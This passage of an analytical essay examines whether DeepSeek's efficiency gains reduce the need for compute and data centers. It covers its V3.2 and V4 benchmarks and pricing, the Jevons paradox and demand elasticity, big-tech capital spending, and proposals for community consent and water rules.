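DeepSeek's designs suggest that scarcity influenced what the company invented. V3 sent each token to at most four machines because the links between DeepSeek's chips were slow. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, DeepSeek later removed that limit and redesigned how it divides work among chips. So at least one of V3's features was a workaround that DeepSeek gave up when it could. But the compressed key-value cache saves memory on any chip, so a company with plenty of chips would want it too.

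Epoch AI doubts that scarce compute produces more innovation overall. The modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute than most. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with less can test fewer ideas, especially ideas whose benefits only appear at large scale. Epoch AI concedes that companies short of compute have more reason to try risky methods, since a failed training run costs a richer company many times more.

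A company with little compute can also copy what others discover or train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Larger companies can copy discoveries too, particularly from a smaller company that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does. Epoch AI thinks distillation mainly helps the follower and could cut the compute it needs several-fold. But performance can drop sharply when the distilled model is very small. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics test, while DeepSeek's distilled versions scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

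Epoch AI judges overall that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. One of its own footnotes contains evidence against this. It estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 operations and speculatively puts o1's at ten times that, yet R1 performed roughly as well as o1. But R1 followed o1 into a new method whose first gains cost little. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and predicted that the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end. If he was right, DeepSeek should have fallen behind as training with reinforcement learning became more expensive.

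### What DeepSeek says about its own limits

DeepSeek's next major paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), opens by saying that the gap between open and closed models appears to be widening and that open models suffer from too little compute in the later stages of training. In the conclusion, DeepSeek admits that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations). It plans to fix this "by scaling up the pre-training compute."

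This is awkward for Hao because it comes from the company she cites as proof that scaling is unnecessary. It also can't be dismissed as an American company justifying its data centers.

V3.2 also combines efficiency with scaling. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In V3.2, a small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or one in 64 for a text of about 131,000 tokens. At the same time, DeepSeek raised its spending on reinforcement learning to more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training (the main training on text), whereas the whole R1 stage had cost about 5 percent as much as V3. DeepSeek reported that performance kept improving as this budget grew.

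Extra computation at inference offset some of the saving in training. DeepSeek's experimental model V3.2-Speciale had a rating of 2701 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, almost the same as the 2708 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000.

DeepSeek carried out its plan to scale up in April 2026, when it previewed two V4 models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that is about three times V3's training compute. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It took about a quarter less training compute than V3, yet its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek used its improved methods to match its older model with less compute and also to train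 a better model with more.

The two V4 models share a design and were trained on almost the same amount of text, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of what size adds. The table shows their scores at the highest reasoning effort, next to the best result among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as reported in *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
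| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 34.1 | 57.9 | 75.6 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88.1 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Fixing real software (SWE Verified) | 79.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| Very hard mathematics (Apex) | 33.0 | 38.3 | 60.9 |

Nearly four times the compute added only about two points on programming problems and on science, but it added 24 on factual questions and 11 on command-line tasks. DeepSeek attributes the factual gap to larger models retaining more knowledge. A model can solve a programming problem by reasoning for longer, but it can't recall a fact it never stored. Efficiency therefore seems to replace scale quite well for some abilities and badly for others. The programming differences are also small partly because every good model already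 scores highly on those tests. On Apex, where models have more room to improve, V4-Pro scored about 23 points below Gemini.

DeepSeek's own estimate was that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

### DeepSeek and the frontier in late 2026

The best recent example for Hao's side is V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on September 10, 2026. It has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro, and uses only 8 billion of them to read each token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro and said it was phasing out the larger model, less than five months after previewing it. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) adds that, by the company's account, V4.1-Flash also beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. Early outside evidence supplied to Franzen suggested that the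 model led in performance for the price but not clearly in ability.

The announcement credits new pre-training methods and "larger-scale RL post-training" (more reinforcement learning). DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new family whose design suits larger models. It also promised a V4.1-Pro but had not released it by mid-November. An October 17 update, V4.1-Flash-1017, shortened the model's outputs, which DeepSeek had named as a limitation of V3.2. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company as saying the update also brought "stronger benchmark performance."

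The American companies had also released newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a generation older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a new record of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 represents about four months of progress. Wins on some tests against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in September would therefore leave DeepSeek some months behind the best models of late November.

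Amodei's prediction was too pessimistic about DeepSeek, which still makes good reasoning models almost two years after R1. But DeepSeek has stayed close to the frontier by using more compute as well as better methods, much as Todd and Brown expected.

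## Whether cheaper AI means fewer data centers

Every question people ask AI adds to the computing needed for inference, so even if a company could train the world's best model on DeepSeek's budget, the number of data centers would still depend on how much more people use AI once it becomes cheaper. Hao hopes that efficiency can spare towns and rivers, but this would require that use not grow fast enough to cancel the savings.

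### The Jevons paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons addressed the same problem in *The Coal Question* (1865), arguing that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. Many people at the time expected them to make the coal last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas." He argued that a furnace that burns less coal per ton makes iron cheaper, so people buy more iron, and ironmakers build furnaces until the whole industry burns more coal. By his account, the coal needed to make a ton of iron in Scotland fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet total consumption rose tenfold. Economists now call this effect the Jevons paradox.

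Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to DeepSeek in January 2025 by predicting that people would use more AI. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* quotes his post on X: "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket." Sam Altman praised R1 on the day Nvidia's shares fell, but wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before" for OpenAI's mission. He wanted the compute for OpenAI's research, which is a different reason from Nadella's. Both had money at stake, since Microsoft rents out data centers and OpenAI had just announced Stargate.

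Whether Nadella was right depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by 1 percent, use rises by about e percent. Suppose an efficiency gain cuts the compute needed for a unit of AI work to a tenth, and the price falls just as far. With constant elasticity, use grows by a factor of 10^e, while each unit needs a tenth as much compute:

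total compute after / total compute before = 10^e × 1/10 = 10^(e−1)

| Elasticity e | AI work done | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | 2 times as much |

When e is 0.5, people use three times as much AI. This cancels some of the saving, but total compute still falls by 68 percent. The paradox appears only when e is above 1.

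The Economist agrees that this can happen and gives lighting as an example. A Babylonian oil lamp produced about 0.06 lumens per watt and a modern LED produces up to 110, and people responded by lighting far more of the world. But it points out that most such "rebound effects" are too small to cancel the whole saving. Technology companies were therefore betting that high prices were keeping customers away and that cheaper AI would bring them in. The Economist doubted this because US Census Bureau figures at the time showed only 5 percent of American firms using AI and 7 percent planning to. Many of the rest found it difficult to use or irrelevant to their business, which lower prices would not change.

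Those adoption figures are from early 2025 and are weak evidence of demand now. Elasticity is hard to estimate from later growth, because demand also rises for reasons other than price. Jevons's example has the same problem. If each ton of iron took less than a third of the coal and total coal use rose tenfold, Scottish iron output must have grown at least thirtyfold. Cheaper iron can't account for all of that growth, since railways and iron ships were creating new demand in the same decades. AI models have likewise been getting better as they get cheaper. If better models and new products multiply demand by D at any given price, the formula becomes D × 10^(e−1). With an elasticity e of 0.5, a little more than a threefold increase in D would cancel the saving from a tenfold efficiency gain. Data centers could then keep multiplying without any Jevons paradox, and Hao would still be right that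 efficiency helps, because there would be even more data centers without the efficiency gain.

### What companies built after the crash

The market fall of January 2025 didn't slow construction. Three of the largest builders gave investors these figures for capital spending:

| Company | Forecast for 2025, early that year | Actual 2025 | First forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $100 billion | about $131 billion | about $200 billion |
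| Alphabet (Google) | $75 billion | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

All three spent more than planned in 2025. Their spending that year totaled about $295 billion, and the midpoints of their first forecasts for 2026 add up to $505 billion. Amazon's figures include warehouses and delivery, so not all of this is for AI.

Stargate also grew in September 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites. These brought its planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, out of a target of 10, and its planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running, but most of the 7 gigawatts was still only planned.

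Inference grew even faster than spending. Google said it was processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, more than 480 trillion a year later, and more than 1,300 trillion by October 2025. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a small model uses much less compute per token. Some of the growth came from features Google switched on by default, such as the AI summaries above its search results. Searchers don't pay for these summaries, so a lower price can't have attracted them.

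These numbers fit Nadella's prediction and Hao's criticism equally well. If companies build out of dogma or fear of competitors, they will keep building whether or not anyone needs the capacity. A better test would be whether a company that was good at saving compute, and had little money to waste, still ran short of it.

### DeepSeek runs short of compute

DeepSeek was that kind of company, relying entirely on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until June 2026, according to The Information. It took its first known step toward building a large data center in April 2026, when it advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, to manage a data center from construction to daily operation. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* connects the plan to growing demand for computing and notes that DeepSeek's service had recently failed for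 almost 12 hours, although an outage can have many causes.

DeepSeek was more direct when it previewed V4 later in April. Baptista reported for Reuters that the company said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity," which also limited how many people could use it. DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply once it had large numbers of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in the second half of the year.

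The price fell earlier than that and then rose. In May, DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on V4-Pro permanent, and according to Digital Pakistan, it didn't confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason. In August, it released the finished version of V4-Pro at a much higher price. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported increases of as much as 1,100 percent, but that figure applies only to text the model has already processed and stored, at peak hours. The table shows the prices in yuan per million tokens.

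| V4-Pro | April | After the May cut | August, peak | August, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| New input | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

Output at peak hours costs 4.5 times as much as it did after the May cut, and slightly more than at launch. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, when Chinese offices are busy. Electricity companies charge more at busy times to spread demand over a limited supply, and DeepSeek's pricing would have the same effect. But DeepSeek (2026) doesn't mention a shortage in its announcement, saying only that the lower off-peak rates allow "more flexible workload scheduling." The company was also losing money and seeking new investors, so it had other reasons to charge more.

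DeepSeek's revenue gives a rough idea of how customers respond to price, since a price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity e is above 1 or demand is growing for some other reason. The Information reports revenue of about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times that of all of 2025. DeepSeek heavily discounted V4-Pro for part of that time. But V4 was also a better model than its predecessor, and the price cuts may have won customers from competitors without increasing total AI use. The revenue growth is therefore consistent with a high elasticity but doesn't measure it.

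### The plan for Ulanqab

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted to add one gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek would build a new facility and rent capacity from other companies. It aimed to have at least part of the site running by late 2027 or early 2028. One gigawatt is nearly a fifth of New York City's average power use. No Chinese company yet operated an AI data center that large, though American companies had projects of 3 and 5 gigawatts.

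The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would draw about 3 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power. The site in Ulanqab would have more than 300 times as much power.

In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays that the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek does not currently plan to train models on them. They would fill only part of the site. Huawei may be able to make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, partly because advanced memory is scarce, and it has other customers to supply. Outlook Business writes that DeepSeek's order could therefore take more than a year to complete.

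DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of this. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* stresses that the reports rely on unnamed sources and that nobody has disclosed whether DeepSeek has signed a contract. The firmest public evidence is the company's own job listings in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, which mention sites as large as "gigawatt-scale campuses," according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026).

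If the reports are accurate, they support Nadella's view more than Altman's, because DeepSeek wants the chips for serving users. Within days of the September report, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which uses less than a third as many parameters per token as V4-Pro. So DeepSeek was cutting the compute used for each answer while planning for far more compute in total, the same pattern Jevons described in ironmaking.

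Competition seems to have influenced DeepSeek too. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" the company into raising $7.4 billion in June, its first outside funding. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported instead that DeepSeek raised the money to keep researchers from leaving for competitors with higher valuations. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) says the fundraising also reflects the growing cost of chips, data centers and specialized staff. Hao could reasonably say that DeepSeek's joining the race she criticizes doesn't make the race wise.

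DeepSeek's compute shortage in April is harder for Hao to attribute to dogma. The company had already built V4-Pro but couldn't offer it to everyone who wanted it. This shows that a company can be exceptionally good at saving compute and still not have enough to serve its users. Export controls made the shortage worse, so it doesn't show that American companies lack chips too.

### Disclosure, consent and limits

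If e is above 1, asking AI companies how much they invest in efficiency, as Hao wanted Congress to do, won't reduce the burden on towns. Her other proposals don't have this problem. In her interview with Hendrix, she said that a company planning a data center should tell the public and the community before breaking ground, and that residents should then be able to refuse, whether because they lack the resources or because they don't expect to share in the economic benefits. She also supported rules on water use, saying that some of OpenAI's largest data centers were in the Arizona desert and used water from the shrinking Colorado River for cooling.

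Defenders of the buildout can reply that use rises because people value what they get. The argument is strong where customers pay. A company that spends $1,000 a month on AI presumably gets at least that much value from it, and highly elastic demand would mean many useful projects had been waiting for a lower price. A town with a veto could block a data center that serves millions of people elsewhere.

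But what customers pay covers only the costs that the seller bears. If a data center strains a town's water supply, a user a thousand miles away doesn't pay for that, so the user's willingness to pay can't show that the benefits outweigh the harm. Asking for the town's consent is one way to account for that harm, because the company then has to offer something in return. If the services are as valuable as their defenders believe, the company should usually be able to afford this. Disclosure is even easier to justify, since residents can't bargain with a company that hides its identity behind a shell company.

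Rules on energy and water reduce the harm done by each unit of compute, so they help whatever the elasticity is. If e is 1.3 and a tenfold efficiency gain doubles total compute, the harm per unit has to fall by half to keep total harm the same. Location can provide some of that reduction. Ulanqab's average temperature is about 4°C, so its data centers need less energy for cooling than those in a desert.

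Limits on size are riskier. If a country capped its total compute at today's level, a tenfold efficiency gain would still let people do ten times as much with AI, but the cap would keep prices higher than they would otherwise be and slow the training of better models. A limit on the size of each data center, which is closer to what Hao proposed, might only lead companies to build more of them or to build where rules are looser. China is already steering data centers toward its western regions, where electricity is cheaper.
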